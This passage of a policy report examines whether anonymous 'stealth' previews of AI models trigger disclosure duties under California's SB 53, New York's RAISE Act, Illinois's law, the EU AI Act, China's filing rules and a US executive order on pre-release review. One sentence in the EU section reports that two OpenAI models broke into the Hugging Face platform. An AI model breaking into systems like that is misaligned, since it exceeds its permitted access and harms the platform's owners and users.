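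Other parts of SB 53 give some support to looking at what the third party does. A large developer's report must describe the results of its risk assessments and the involvement of outside evaluators, who need access before the report exists. Without an exception, giving them access would itself make the report due. An exception for people who are there to evaluate the model solves this problem without covering the general public. The legislature also wanted the public to have "timely and accurate information", which developers could delay for months if calling a release a test were enough to qualify for the exception.

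Developers can reasonably reply that the legislature could have limited the exception to safety evaluation, to experts or to private access, but did not. The wording does not rule out an evaluation by thousands of programmers.

The word "primary" allows a developer to have other aims, as long as evaluation or development is the main one. By contrast, the research exemption in the EU's AI Act requires a "sole purpose", as *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* (Kwon and Casper, 2026) notes. SB 53 gives no method for ranking mixed aims. A court could ask whether the developer would still have run the test if it had expected no publicity, or had expected to learn nothing about the model.

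### What would show the main purpose?

Free access is weak evidence either way. It is consistent with a test, because the developer earns nothing from it, but companies also give products away to win customers. OpenRouter's stealth agreement complicates the matter by treating users' content as given in exchange for access.

Very heavy use counts against an evaluation purpose, because a developer learns less from each extra task. Suppose a model fails on 5% of coding tasks. After 10,000 independent tasks, the standard error of the measured failure rate is √(0.05 × 0.95 / 10,000), or about 0.2 percentage points. If a long coding task uses a million tokens, the 200 trillion tokens Space Bunny handled would cover 200 million such tasks. A developer might need more than 10,000 tasks to find rare faults. It might also want to know whether its servers can cope at peak hours, though testing the servers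 is arguably not the same as evaluating the model.

A test's claim to the exception also depends on its data terms. OpenCode promised that the providers of Ox Alpha and Space Bunny wouldn't keep prompts or train on them. Under those terms, a developer can still count errors and read reviews, but it can't go back and study what went wrong. Training on users' prompts looks like "developing" the model, so a test with worse privacy terms could have a better claim to the exception. That claim covers only work on the model being tested, not collecting prompts to train its successor.

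Publicity is neither development nor evaluation, but an advertisement by the host doesn't prove what the developer wanted. The best evidence would be the developer's plans and messages, such as a list of questions the test was meant to answer. Outsiders would normally see these only in an investigation or a lawsuit.

### Four cases

The first three rows of the table assume that the model is above the threshold.

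| Case | What the text settles | Likely result, by inference | What no court or agency has decided |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arena entry under a code name | The model is available to a third party, so the developer needs the exception | Exempt | Whether the exception still applies if the developer mainly wants attention |
| A week of free marketplace access | Being free or anonymous doesn't prevent deployment | Probably deployment if anyone can use the model for any work | Whose purpose counts, and how to rank mixed aims |
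| Silent trial in the developer's own product | Access for staff alone is not deployment | Probably deployment, except perhaps in a small experiment | Whether people can evaluate a model without knowing it is there |
| Any test of a model below 10²⁶ operations | The model is not a frontier model, so no report is due | No inference needed | Nothing, if the amount of computing is known |

A developer has the strongest case for the exception when it enters a model in an arena. The developer wants a score, the visitor votes on the answers, and Arena removes an unreleased model after collecting the votes, so it matters little whether the developer's purpose or the visitor's counts. Some visitors will use the answers without voting, and entering many variants may be unfair to rivals, but neither changes the test's main purpose. The developer would have a weaker case if it already had its results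 and left the model up to attract attention at the top of a public ranking.

On a marketplace, customers choose the model and connect it to their own tools, mostly to get work done. If their purpose counts, the listing is deployment. If the developer's purpose counts, the answer depends on the evidence. A developer could strengthen its case that the listing is a test by limiting the number of users, asking them for structured feedback and ending the test once it had enough results. An open listing without these features looks more like an early release. The report would then be due on the first day of the listing rather than at the reveal, which is at least 25 days earlier for a test as long as Space Bunny's.

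Customers in a silent trial can't knowingly evaluate a model, because they don't know they are using it. A company could still argue that it was evaluating the model if it gave the new version to 1% of users for a few days and compared its answers with the old version's. That argument would be much weaker if the company moved all its paying customers to the new model. When a partner runs the trial, as Microsoft did with an early GPT-4 in Bing, the developer has given its model to another company for use in a product, which would normally be deployment under SB 53's definition.

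The developer might also say that its silent change was too small to report. SB 53 leaves much of this judgement to companies, because it requires a large developer's framework to describe how the developer decides when a modification is substantial. Kwon and Casper, writing about internal systems, warn that many small changes can add up without any one triggering disclosure. A company could hardly use this argument for an entirely new model offered under an old product name.

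Ox Alpha, the model in the best-documented marketplace test, falls below the threshold. Its training took roughly 3 × 10²⁴ operations by the rule of thumb used earlier. Even if Z.ai had used ten times that on later reinforcement learning, the total would have been only about a third of the threshold. In summer 2026, Mondaq's *Illinois Imposes Transparency And Safety Obligations On Frontier AI Systems* reported that only a handful of models exceeded 10²⁶ operations, but analysts expected about 30 to do so by 2027 and more than 200 by 2030.

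The California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee (2025) recorded that amendments had excluded models below the threshold to meet opponents' concerns. The state's Department of Technology must review the main definitions every year, starting by 1 January 2027, and consider whether people other than the developer can check that a model is covered. Outsiders can't easily check this for a stealth model, since even the tester who traced Ox Alpha to Z.ai got its size badly wrong.

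### Duties that continue during an exempt test

A developer whose test falls under the exception must still report critical safety incidents involving its frontier models, deployed or not, to California's Office of Emergency Services. Reportable incidents include a loss of control that causes death or injury, but not a deleted database or leaked source code. The developer has 15 days to report, or 24 hours to alert a suitable authority if someone is in imminent danger. A large developer must also continue to follow its safety framework, which covers all its frontier models, including those it hasn't deployed.

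The rules for internal and external use leave a gap between them. Large developers send the Office confidential summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use, normally every three months. A public test isn't internal use in the ordinary sense. If it doesn't count as deployment either, the developer can let thousands of outsiders use a frontier model without giving the public or the state a summary of the test's risks.

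### Does anonymity itself break a rule?

If a marketplace test is deployment, the developer can't keep the new model's existence secret, because it must publish the report on its own website. It might still be able to leave the anonymous listing unclaimed. The report doesn't have to include a code name, or even the model's name, so the developer could publish it under the planned product name, though people would probably connect the two quickly. A court might also find that the developer hadn't published the report "clearly and conspicuously" if users of the stealth model couldn't tell that the report was about that model. But SB 53 doesn't expressly require anyone to name the developer on the host's site.

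The right to redact doesn't help a developer stay anonymous. SB 53 lets developers remove information from the report when necessary to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security, or to comply with another law. They must describe the kind of information removed and why, as far as they can without revealing it, and keep the full version for five years. A developer could redact a training method or the details of a dangerous test result, but it couldn't use this right to skip the report or publish it late. Removing its name would do little to hide its identity, because the report appears on its own website.

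The ban on false statements is also narrow. A frontier developer must not make materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk from its models or how it manages that risk, and a large developer must not mislead people about whether it follows its framework. Reasonable statements made in good faith are exempt. Using a code name or declining to identify the maker is not a statement about either subject. If a stealth model gave a false answer about who trained it, its developer would probably not break this rule either, although other laws on deception might apply.

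A developer could break the rule through other things it says during the test. For example, if its own assessment found that a model could carry out a billion-dollar cyberattack without supervision, describing the model as harmless in the listing would be a false statement about catastrophic risk, even if the listing didn't name the developer. A developer could also face a penalty if its framework promised a full risk assessment before any outsider used a new model, but it put an unassessed one on a marketplace. Gluck lists failure to comply with the framework as a separate ground for a penalty.

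### New York and Illinois

New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act became law in December 2025, and the governor signed major amendments on 27 March 2026. The amended text, in the New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026), defines "deploy" the same way California's law does, including the exception. The Illinois version differs slightly.

| | California | New York | Illinois |
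|---|---|---|---|
| In force | 1 January 2026 | 1 January 2027 | 1 January 2027, with frameworks and audits from 2028 |
| Purposes that are exempt | Developing or evaluating | Developing or evaluating | Researching, developing or evaluating |
| Registration of large developers | None | Every two years | Every year |
| Time to report a critical safety incident | 15 days | 72 hours | 72 hours |
| Highest penalty for a missing report | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million | $1 million, then $3 million |

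New York's main addition is a power to make rules, held by the Office of Digital Innovation, Governance, Integrity and Trust, a new part of the state's Department of Financial Services. The office can adopt regulations to implement the Act, and may consider additional reporting or publication requirements that would help safety and transparency. It could therefore plausibly define "primary purpose", or require developers to notify it in confidence about anonymous previews. It couldn't abolish the exception, which is in the Act itself. Nobody has tested how far its power to add requirements extends.

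A large developer must also register before it develops, deploys or operates a frontier model in New York. Developing a model is enough to trigger this duty, so the evaluation exception doesn't remove it. The state opened its registration portal in November 2026, and companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic have until 1 January to register, according to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act*.

Officials probably couldn't use the register to find out who made a stealth model. Each company gives its business names, addresses, major owners and three contacts, but it doesn't have to list its models. A code name such as Ox Alpha is a model's name rather than a business name, so it probably wouldn't appear. Kwon and Casper make the same criticism about internal systems. An official who already knew which company had made a stealth model could use the register to find a contact there.

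Illinois's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (SB 315), which the governor signed on 6 July 2026, also exempts access for the primary purpose of "researching" a frontier model. This could help a developer that wants to see how people use a model, the reason OpenRouter's co-founder gave for the Quasar Alpha test. But the research has to be about the model, and finding out what customers would pay is market research.

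Two other bills in the Illinois General Assembly used different wording. SB 3312 used California's exception without "researching", and the other bill defined "deploy" to include the developer's own use of a model. The legislature therefore probably included "researching" in the final Act deliberately, though the word's effect on a public preview is uncertain.

Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) explains that the duties to publish a framework and undergo audits begin on 1 January 2028. The clause on transparency reports has no separate start date, so it appears to apply from the beginning of 2027. In that first year, a large developer would have to summarise risk assessments made under a framework that California and New York would require but Illinois would not require until 2028.

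### Who might settle the question?

The National Law Review's *New York RAISE Act* describes state guidance on registration and on when to file summaries of internal risk, but none so far on the meaning of "deploy". In California, the legislature removed a clause from SB 53 that would have let the attorney general adjust one of its definitions by regulation, and no state agency has broad power to make rules under the law. A binding answer there would have to come from a court or new legislation.

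*Trust but Verify*, a report for the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace (Singer, Ziosi and colleagues, 2026), describes SB 53 as a way to gather evidence for later policy. Companies disclose how they manage risk, and government bodies check what they disclose. The early choices it highlights include which companies the law should cover, how detailed their frameworks should be and how officials should sort incident reports. The boundary between a test and a deployment deserves similar attention, because it determines when the public gets a large developer's account of a model's risks.

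For now, companies have to decide for themselves whether these laws cover a stealth test. Mondaq's *How GCs Can Get Ahead Of California's Transparency In Frontier Artificial Intelligence* advises their lawyers to identify every use that "may constitute 'deployment'". A cautious developer could publish the report on the first day of a preview, which would give up most of the test's secrecy. Another could write down what it wants to learn, limit the test to that purpose and rely on the exception.

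An Illinois auditor who learns of a developer's anonymous preview of a frontier model may be the first outsider who has to decide whether it was a deployment. From 2028, large developers in Illinois must hire an independent auditor each year to check, among other things, whether they published transparency reports when required. The developer must publish the audit report, with any permitted redactions, within 30 days of receiving it. The auditor's view wouldn't bind a court, but it would give the attorney general a reason to seek a ruling.

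## How do the European Union and China treat a model tested before its launch?

The US state laws exempt access that is mainly for evaluating a model. The European Union's AI Act has no such exemption, and most of its duties for developers begin when a model first reaches the EU market. An arena entry that is exempt in California could therefore trigger duties in the EU. China's rules apply to services open to the public in mainland China, so they probably don't cover a test that runs only on foreign platforms.

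*Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) amended the EU's AI Act in July 2026. Among other changes, it postponed the rules for high-risk systems to December 2027, or August 2028 for those built into regulated products, according to Help Net Security's *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope* (2026). Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) gives the full amended text. The amendments did not change the provisions that matter most to a stealth test, which are the definitions of market placement, the exclusion for research and the two-week notice for the largest models.

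### When does a test put a model on the EU market?

Under Article 3(10), a company makes a model available on the market when it supplies the model for distribution or use in the EU as part of a commercial activity. Article 3(9) defines "placing on the market" as the first such supply.

The definition applies even when access is free, because it covers supply "whether in return for payment or free of charge". A company that tests its next product on potential customers is also engaged in commercial activity, even if it earns nothing from doing so.

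Using a foreign host doesn't exempt the test either. The Act covers developers outside the EU that place models on its market, and recital 97 lists access through an API as one way of doing so. It is less clear whether a worldwide listing counts as supplying the EU market. Under the EU's general regulation on market surveillance, an online offer counts if it targets users in the EU. That regulation wasn't written for AI models, but a court might apply the same criterion. Z.ai could point out that Ox Alpha wasn't available through OpenRouter's regional service for Europe. But Europeans could use the ordinary service, and a developer that wanted to stay off the EU market could ask the host to block them.

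A developer might also object that it isn't yet a "provider", the Act's term for the company that bears these duties. Article 3(3) defines a provider as a body that develops a model and places it on the market or puts a system into service "under its own name or trademark", and a stealth test withholds the name. But the quoted words may apply only to putting a system into service, not to placing a model on the market. A court would probably be reluctant to let a company avoid its duties by using a code name. If the developer's reading were correct, there might be no provider during the test, since the host neither developed the model nor commissioned it.

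Developers have a better argument in the Commission's Blue Guide (2022), its general guidance on EU product law. Under the guide, a manufacturer doesn't place a product on the market by handing over a pre-production unit for testing. This argument fits a preview for a dozen partners who have agreed to report faults, but it fits an open marketplace listing poorly because any customer can use the model for ordinary work. An arena entry falls somewhere in between, since visitors use the answers but get the model only by chance.

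A silent trial inside an existing product can also put a model on the market. Kwon and Casper point to another part of recital 97, under which a model counts as placed on the market once its developer builds it into a system and puts that system into service. This applies only if the model is new. Under the European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of obligations for providers of general-purpose AI models* (2025), everything a developer does after a large initial training run counts as work on the same model. A model from a fresh training run would therefore count as new, but a further-trained version of one already on sale would not. Dozens of arena variants could count as one model if they came from the same run. Freshfields' *EU AI Act unpacked #27* explains that the guidelines aren't binding, but that the Commission will base its enforcement on them.

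### Does the exclusion for testing help?

Article 2(8) of the EU AI Act exempts research, testing and development that takes place before a company places a model or system on the market or puts a system into service. The exemption doesn't extend to "testing in real world conditions", but the Act defines such testing only for AI systems, so this limit may not cover stealth tests of models.

A model becomes part of a system when someone adds what people need to use it, such as a chat page, instructions and tools. Article 3(57) of the EU AI Act defines real-world testing as temporarily testing a system for its intended purpose outside a laboratory, to gather data and check that the system complies with the Act. A bare model that programmers reach through an API doesn't fit this definition well.

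Read literally, the limit doesn't apply to models, so a developer can rely on the exclusion until it places the model on the market. Recital 25 (reproduced on artificialintelligenceact.eu) supports this reading, because it preserves the Act's separate rules on real-world tests and supervised testing programmes, which are about systems. Someone could still argue for a wider reading, because the rest of Article 2(8) refers to both systems and models.

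The choice of reading matters little for an open marketplace test, because if the listing is the model's first supply to the EU market, the exclusion ends when the listing opens. It matters more for a closed trial with outsiders, where a developer can plausibly argue that it hasn't supplied the market. Apollo Research, an AI safety organisation, reads Article 2(8) as covering only work done before any deployment, such as planning, initial training and later improvements to the model. The definition of a general-purpose model has a similar exception for research and prototyping, which also ends when the model is placed on the market.

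For high-risk systems, such as some used in hiring or education, Article 60 offers a legal way to test on people before market placement. The developer must:

- get a national authority's approval for its plan (in most countries, 30 days without a reply counts as approval)
- register the test
- finish within six months, or twelve with an extension
- obtain informed consent from the people taking part

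Under Article 61, these people must also receive contact details for the provider or its legal representative. The representative's details might be enough, so the Act doesn't rule out an unnamed developer. But a test on OpenRouter has no approved plan or registration. Real-world testing doesn't count as market placement under the Act "provided that" it meets the conditions, which suggests that a public test can count if it doesn't meet them.

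A general coding assistant is usually not high-risk, so its developer can't use Article 60. The developer could instead apply to join a regulatory sandbox, a supervised testing programme open to any innovative AI system. The July amendments let the AI Office set one up for systems whose developer also made the underlying model, and gave national governments until 2 August 2027 to have their own running. *Beware! The AI Act Can Also Apply to Your AI Research Practices* (2025) argues that the Act often fails to account for how AI researchers work, and the gap between models and systems is a good example.

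### Which duties apply, and who sees the results?

The European Commission considers a model general-purpose if its training took more than 10²³ operations and it can generate language, or images or video from text. Under Article 51, a model trained with more than 10²⁵ operations is presumed to have "high-impact capabilities", which classes it as a model with systemic risk. The earlier estimate for Ox Alpha, 3 × 10²⁴ operations, is about 30 times the lower threshold and about a third of the higher one. Ox Alpha was therefore probably a general-purpose model without systemic risk, although the Commission can designate a model below the higher threshold as having systemic risk if its abilities or impact justify it.

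| Duty | Which models | Who sees the result |
|---|---|---|
| Notice that the model meets the systemic-risk criterion (Article 52) | Systemic risk | The Commission |
| Technical documentation, including training and test results (Article 53) | All, except open models without systemic risk | The AI Office and national authorities, on request |
| Information on abilities and limits (Article 53) | All, except open models without systemic risk | Companies that build on the model |
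| Summary of the training content (Article 53) | All | Everyone |
| Safety evaluation, risk reduction, cybersecurity and reports of serious incidents (Article 55) | Systemic risk | Mainly the AI Office |

A developer from outside the EU must also appoint a representative there before placing the model on the market, unless the model is open and has no systemic risk. All developers need a policy for complying with EU copyright law.

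A model counts as open only if its developer has published its weights, architecture and instructions for use under a free licence. Z.ai published the weights of GLM-5.3-Flash when it acknowledged the model as its own. For the six days before that, Z.ai was arguably required to have the documentation and an EU representative, even if the open release then exempted it from both requirements.

The duty to publish a summary of training content is the hardest to reconcile with anonymity. The Commission's template has fields for the names of the developer and the model, and the summary is due by the time the model reaches the EU market. The developer could give the planned product name instead of the code name, but, as with California's transparency report, this would probably not hide the link between the two names for long.

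The notice to the Commission is confidential and comes much earlier. Under Article 52, the developer must send it without delay, and at most two weeks after the model meets the high-impact criterion "or it becomes known that it will be met". A company planning a training run of more than 10²⁵ operations can know before the run is finished that its model will meet the criterion. Early notice is meant to let the AI Office anticipate the model's placement on the market (Recital 112). The notice must include the information needed to show that the model meets the criterion, and the developer may also argue that the model exceptionally poses no systemic risk. The developer doesn't need the Commission's permission to continue.

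Article 78 of the AI Act obliges officials to protect trade secrets and confidential business information. They may request only data that they strictly need, and must store it securely and delete it once they no longer need it. The identity of a stealth model's developer would probably qualify as confidential business information during the test. The Commission must publish a list of models with systemic risk. However, the Act sets no deadline for adding a model and requires the Commission to respect trade secrets, so the Commission can wait to list a stealth model until the developer identifies itself. The Commission may share confidential information with regulators outside the EU that have agreed to keep it confidential.

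### The Code of Practice and its Model Report

Developers can voluntarily follow the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, published in July 2025, to show that they meet these duties. Its safety chapter, which covers models with systemic risk, requires a Model Report describing the model's abilities, evaluation results and safeguards. Kwon and Casper explain that the Code ties this detailed report to market placement. Before a model is placed on the market, the AI Office mainly receives the company's safety framework, a high-level account of how it manages risk, and reports of any serious incidents.

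The developer must give the AI Office a Model Report by the time it places the model on the market. In some cases, a developer acting in good faith can send an interim version first and the full report up to 15 business days later, which is longer than the whole Ox Alpha test. The public may get only a summary, and only if publishing one is necessary to assess or reduce systemic risk. A developer could therefore give officials a full account of a powerful model on the first day of an anonymous listing without telling users who made it. California's rules don't allow this, because the transparency report they require is public.

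If the released model differs from the anonymous one, the developer may have to update the report. The Code requires an update when the developer has reasonable grounds to believe that its earlier case for the model's safety no longer holds, so the decision depends largely on the developer's own judgement.

According to *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators* (Soares, 2026), Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI have signed the Code. X signed only the safety chapter, and Meta hasn't signed. Soares doesn't mention any of the Chinese developers behind this year's stealth tests, though her list isn't complete. A developer that hasn't signed still has the legal duties, but must find another way to show the Commission that it meets them.

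### What the regulator knows before the public does

Suppose an American developer that has signed the whole Code trains a model with systemic risk, tests it anonymously on a marketplace open to Europeans, and reveals its name after 25 days.

| Date | Event | What the AI Office should know | What the public should know |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 March | The developer learns that its training run will exceed 10²⁵ operations | Nothing yet | Nothing |
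| 15 March | Last day for the notice | That the model exists, or soon will, and meets the criterion | Nothing |
| 1 July | Tests with a few partners begin | The same, plus any serious incident | Nothing |
| 1 September | The anonymous listing opens | The Model Report, and other documents on request | The code name, and the summary of training content |
| 26 September | The reveal | No change | The developer's name and the released model |

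The AI Office would know about the model for 195 days before the public could be sure who made it. The stealth test would come late, after the notice and just as the heavier duties begin.

Officials might still not recognise the model on the marketplace. Article 52 doesn't require the notice to mention a code name or a planned anonymous test. If the developer regards the listing as testing, it will also hold back the Model Report until the official launch. Officials who suspected a particular developer could ask it for information under Article 91. But that power covers only model providers, and a marketplace that only offers other companies' models is probably not one, so officials might have to ask several likely developers instead of getting the name from the marketplace.

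This sequence doesn't apply to smaller models. Ox Alpha was probably trained with fewer than 10²⁵ operations, so Z.ai didn't have to give notice, and the AI Office may have known no more about the model than ordinary users did.

### What has enforcement shown so far?

The developers' duties began in August 2025, but the Commission could enforce them only from 2 August 2026 (高, 2026, *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段*). It can now fine a developer up to €15 million or 3% of its worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher.

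*Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*, by Mätzler, a lawyer whose firm represents model developers in the EU, says the AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August. Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* dates the requests to 29 August. If Mätzler's date is right, the AI Office sent them while Ox Alpha was still anonymous.

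One set of requests covered safety, security, outside evaluation and the monitoring of models already on the market. The Commission didn't name the recipients, but its executive vice-president, Henna Virkkunen, reportedly confirmed that they included developers of some of the most advanced models. Another set went to more than 30 companies that had neither published a summary of their training content nor taken part in informal talks with the AI Office. Many developers had evidently ignored this duty to publish even for models under their own names, so a missing summary during a stealth test would hardly stand out.

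No publicly known request, order or fine concerns a stealth test. The European Commission may have asked about one in private, but it has published no view on whether an anonymous preview counts as placing a model on the market.

The Commission has also opened a public complaints tool, a whistleblower tool and a channel for companies that build on other developers' models, according to The Brussels Times' *EU's landmark AI Act imposes sweeping controls on tech giants*. A developer's anonymity also makes complaints harder. Under Article 89, a company that builds on a model and complains about its developer must give a point of contact for that developer. The Commission's panel of independent experts must do the same under Article 90 when it warns of a systemic risk. During the Ox Alpha test, a complainant could have given only the host's details or a guess.

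A duty to inform the AI Office also doesn't guarantee that the office will be the first to know. After two OpenAI models broke into the AI platform Hugging Face in July, Brando Benifei, who had led work on the AI Act in the European Parliament, complained that the EU had found out from a company blog post, 高 reports. The order of events in the table depends on developers recognising that a duty applies and meeting it.

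### China's filing rules

China's main rules are the Interim Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services, in force since August 2023. Under Article 2, they apply to services that generate text, images, audio, video or other content for the public in mainland China. They don't apply to a company that develops or uses the technology without offering it to the public there. Offering a model through an API counts as a service under Article 22.

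Article 17 requires providers of services that could shape public opinion or mobilise people to carry out a security assessment and file their algorithms with the authorities. This covers a general chatbot open to everyone, but the provider of a model that only writes code could more easily argue that it is exempt. Under separate rules from 2022, providers must file the algorithm within ten working days after the service begins. In practice, the Cyberspace Administration of China, the internet regulator, also runs a registration process for generative models, which developers normally complete before a public launch.

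China's security assessment is mainly about content. Under technical requirements that the country's cybersecurity standards committee issued in February 2024, assessors check at least 4,000 items of training data by hand, and at least 96% must be acceptable. The model must also refuse at least 95% of a sample of questions that it shouldn't answer. The assessment covers much less about whether a model could help someone carry out a cyberattack, which is one of the systemic risks that the EU's rules address.

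Chinese officials, like European ones, can know about a model before the public does and must protect the trade secrets they learn. But China's regulator publishes lists of registered services and their providers. It also announced in April 2024 that products using a registered model should display the model's name and registration number. This makes it difficult to run an anonymous test open to everyone in mainland China.

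A test that runs only on foreign platforms probably isn't subject to the filing duties if the mainland public can't use it, because the measures don't cover a Chinese company merely for developing a model in China. This is less clear if people on the mainland can use the foreign platform freely, since the developer is then arguably serving the domestic public from abroad. Article 20 lets the regulator have other agencies block foreign services that break the rules, so the regulator could cut off access to the listing. It could also pressure a developer based in China in ways it couldn't pressure an American one.

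Z.ai could therefore have tested Ox Alpha on OpenRouter and OpenCode without a new filing in China, but still had duties in the EU, where it has no known base. Its Chinese duties would begin when it offered the model to the public in China. If it already had a registered service there, it might only need to update the filing. None of the Chinese developers is known to have chosen a foreign host to avoid registration, and wanting to reach foreign programmers is enough to explain the choice.

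## What does US federal review before release require, and who learns of it?

No US federal statute appears to require developers to notify the government before releasing a model. Federal review is based on Executive Order 14409, which President Donald Trump signed on 2 June 2026. Developers take part voluntarily and most of the details are secret, so officials could know all about a stealth model while its users don't know who made it or whether anyone has reviewed it.

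### What the order sets up

*Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026) ordered agencies to develop, within 60 days, a voluntary framework and a classified benchmark that measures a model's "advanced cyber capabilities". The director of the National Security Agency (NSA) consults other officials and sets the threshold at which a model becomes a "covered frontier model".

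California and the EU, by contrast, set their thresholds mainly by the number of arithmetic operations used in training. The federal order could cover a fairly small model that was unusually good at hacking while leaving out a much larger one. The order's threshold doesn't depend on whether a model could help someone make a biological weapon.

Under the framework, a developer can ask whether a model still in development is covered and can give the government early access to it. The developer can also help choose "trusted partners", outside organisations that get the model early, partly to strengthen the security of critical infrastructure. Government access comes with conditions on confidentiality, intellectual property and nondisclosure, so it needn't end the secrecy of a stealth test.

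This part of the order doesn't authorise a mandatory licence or permit. According to an analysis in Just Security, the order couldn't lawfully have created one, because it invokes no statute that would allow it.

### Thirty days before what?

The government can have access for up to 30 days before release, but accounts differ on which release this means. Fortune (2026) described access 30 days before "broader release", and several other outlets described it similarly. The non-profit Protect Democracy's *Complaint* (2026), filed in a lawsuit over the framework, describes exclusive access before any other entity gets the model. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) refers to release to trusted partners in its summary of the order, but to public release in its discussion.

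Under the order, developers give the government access for up to 30 days "before they plan to release such models to other trusted partners", so the period is counted back from the partner release rather than the public launch. If a developer plans to give its model to trusted partners on 1 October and to everyone on 1 November, the government's access could start as early as 1 September, 61 days before the public launch. If the 30 days were counted back from the public launch, access could not start until 2 October, a day after the partners got the model.

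Thirty days is a maximum, so a review could be much shorter. The order doesn't promise the government exclusive access, so Protect Democracy's description is slightly overstated. A developer could presumably hire an outside testing company during the same period. The framework may set more detailed rules, but the government hasn't published it.

### Would a stealth test count as a release?

A marketplace test is much closer to a public release than to a release to trusted partners, because any customer can use the model. The order doesn't define "release", but it has no exception for evaluation like the one in the state laws. If the government is supposed to see a powerful model before selected hospitals and banks do, it would make little sense for a developer to offer the model to every programmer first. A developer that wanted to follow the order would therefore show officials a covered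 model before listing it under a code name.

The case is weaker for an arena, where visitors can't choose a stealth model and so could hardly use one for a cyberattack. But the order doesn't distinguish between the two kinds of test.

A developer that skipped the review wouldn't violate the order, since taking part is voluntary. It might not realise that its model was covered, because the threshold is based on a classified benchmark. The review may also miss most known stealth tests. Semafor relays a Politico report that the review would cover only the top products of US developers. Chinese companies made most of the stealth models identified in 2026.

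### How voluntary is the review?

Ten days after Trump signed the order, his administration used a different power to restrict two models already on the market. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) reports that at 5:21 p.m. on 12 June the company received an export-control directive barring all foreign nationals, including those employed by Anthropic, from using Fable 5 and Mythos 5. According to the Atlantic Council's *The Fable 5 shutdown and the troubling precedent it sets*, Anthropic couldn't reliably check its users' nationality and reportedly had as little as 90 minutes to comply, so it switched both models off for everyone.

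The order followed reports that Amazon researchers had found a way around Fable 5's safeguards. Anthropic replied that the demonstration it had reviewed revealed only a few minor, already known flaws that other public models could also find. The US government and the UK's AI Security Institute had helped test the safeguards before the launch. Testing a model with the government before release therefore doesn't guarantee that the government will leave it on the market.

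A second letter, on 26 June, let "certain trusted partners" use the models again. Fable 5 returned for everyone on 1 July, but Mythos 5 remained limited to approved US organisations. The National Law Review's *Choosing Between U.S. and Chinese AI Models* notes that the government published nothing about the episode in the Federal Register. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick wrote that Anthropic's commitments included coordinating with the government on future models, but the terms were negotiated privately and gave other companies little guidance.

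OpenAI's GPT-5.6 was the next test of how voluntary the process was. Axios' *OpenAI releases powerful new GPT-5.6 model under restrictions* (2026) reported that OpenAI released the model on 26 June to about 20 companies instead of the general public. OpenAI said in *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol* that the government had requested the limit and knew which partners were taking part. The company accepted the limit as a short-term step but argued that it shouldn't become "the long-term default".

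The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the Commerce Department's testing unit, evaluated the model. Quartz (2026) reports that the model's abilities in biology, as well as coding and cybersecurity, drew officials' attention, although the order's benchmark covers only cyber abilities. On 8 July, according to Axios, the administration gave OpenAI the "green light" for a broad launch.

Quartz says the restricted rollout went beyond the voluntary order because it produced a list of users the government helped select. The order provides for choosing trusted partners together, so the list alone doesn't go beyond it. But the order gives the government no power to delay a public launch until it is satisfied.

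The Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* argues that these steps together amount to licensing, since OpenAI had just seen what could happen to a company that displeased the government. Nobody has shown that officials threatened OpenAI, and the company called its decision voluntary. But the order expressly preserves agencies' existing legal powers, which include export controls. A US developer that surprised officials with a powerful model under a code name would take a considerable risk, even though the order doesn't require it to tell them.

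### Who has seen the framework?

Agencies finished the framework by the 1 August deadline. Two days later, an unnamed White House official told reporters that it was unclassified but that the government didn't have to "broadcast" it. Officials went over the framework with invited companies on 4 August, and Axios' *White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps* (2026) reported that only companies in the process would get the details. But officials also told the companies they were planning a public event to promote the framework, according to Semafor's *White House’s AI framework close-hold fuels industry concerns*.

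Protect Democracy requested the text on 7 August under the Freedom of Information Act, the federal public-records law, and sued on 1 September. The government released 132 pages in mid-September, but officials had redacted nearly everything of interest, according to *Secret US AI evaluation framework has been partly revealed* (Marcus, 2026).

In the next response, on 30 October, the Office of the National Cyber Director, which coordinates cyber policy in the White House, withheld all 30 records it had found, 60 pages in total. The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework* reports that the office did so despite a September agreement with Protect Democracy.

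The government had to list the records it was withholding, and Bot Mutiny's *White House Withholds All 30 AI Framework Records* (2026) summarises the list. One record is the framework itself, a seven-page document dated 31 July. Another is a draft of an executive order from May, which the government cites as the record on its legal authority. The other 28 are messages to AI laboratories identifying trusted partners whom the government had cleared to use a covered model before release. The earliest message dates from 25 June, so the government was approving partners five weeks before it finished the rules for doing so.

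The government is withholding the framework partly under an exemption for information classified to protect national security. This is hard to reconcile with the official's statement in August that the framework was unclassified. Officials may have classified it later, or may be relying on the exemption for only part of it. Bot Mutiny found no court ruling on the government's reasons.

The table shows who has each kind of information.

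| Information | Who has it | What the public gets |
|---|---|---|
| The framework's text | The government and participating companies | Its title, date and length |
| The threshold for a covered model | The government, which can share its assessments with developers and researchers | That it depends on cyber abilities |
| Which models are under review | The government and each model's developer | Only what a developer or official chooses to reveal |
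| The trusted partners | The government and the laboratories concerned | No official list |
| The results of a review | The government, and the developer if officials share them | No guaranteed report |

CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* reports that neither the government nor a company has to announce that a review took place. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, chose to reveal that the company had submitted its Astra model and called the process "productive". A company running a stealth test couldn't say this about the model without revealing whose model it was.

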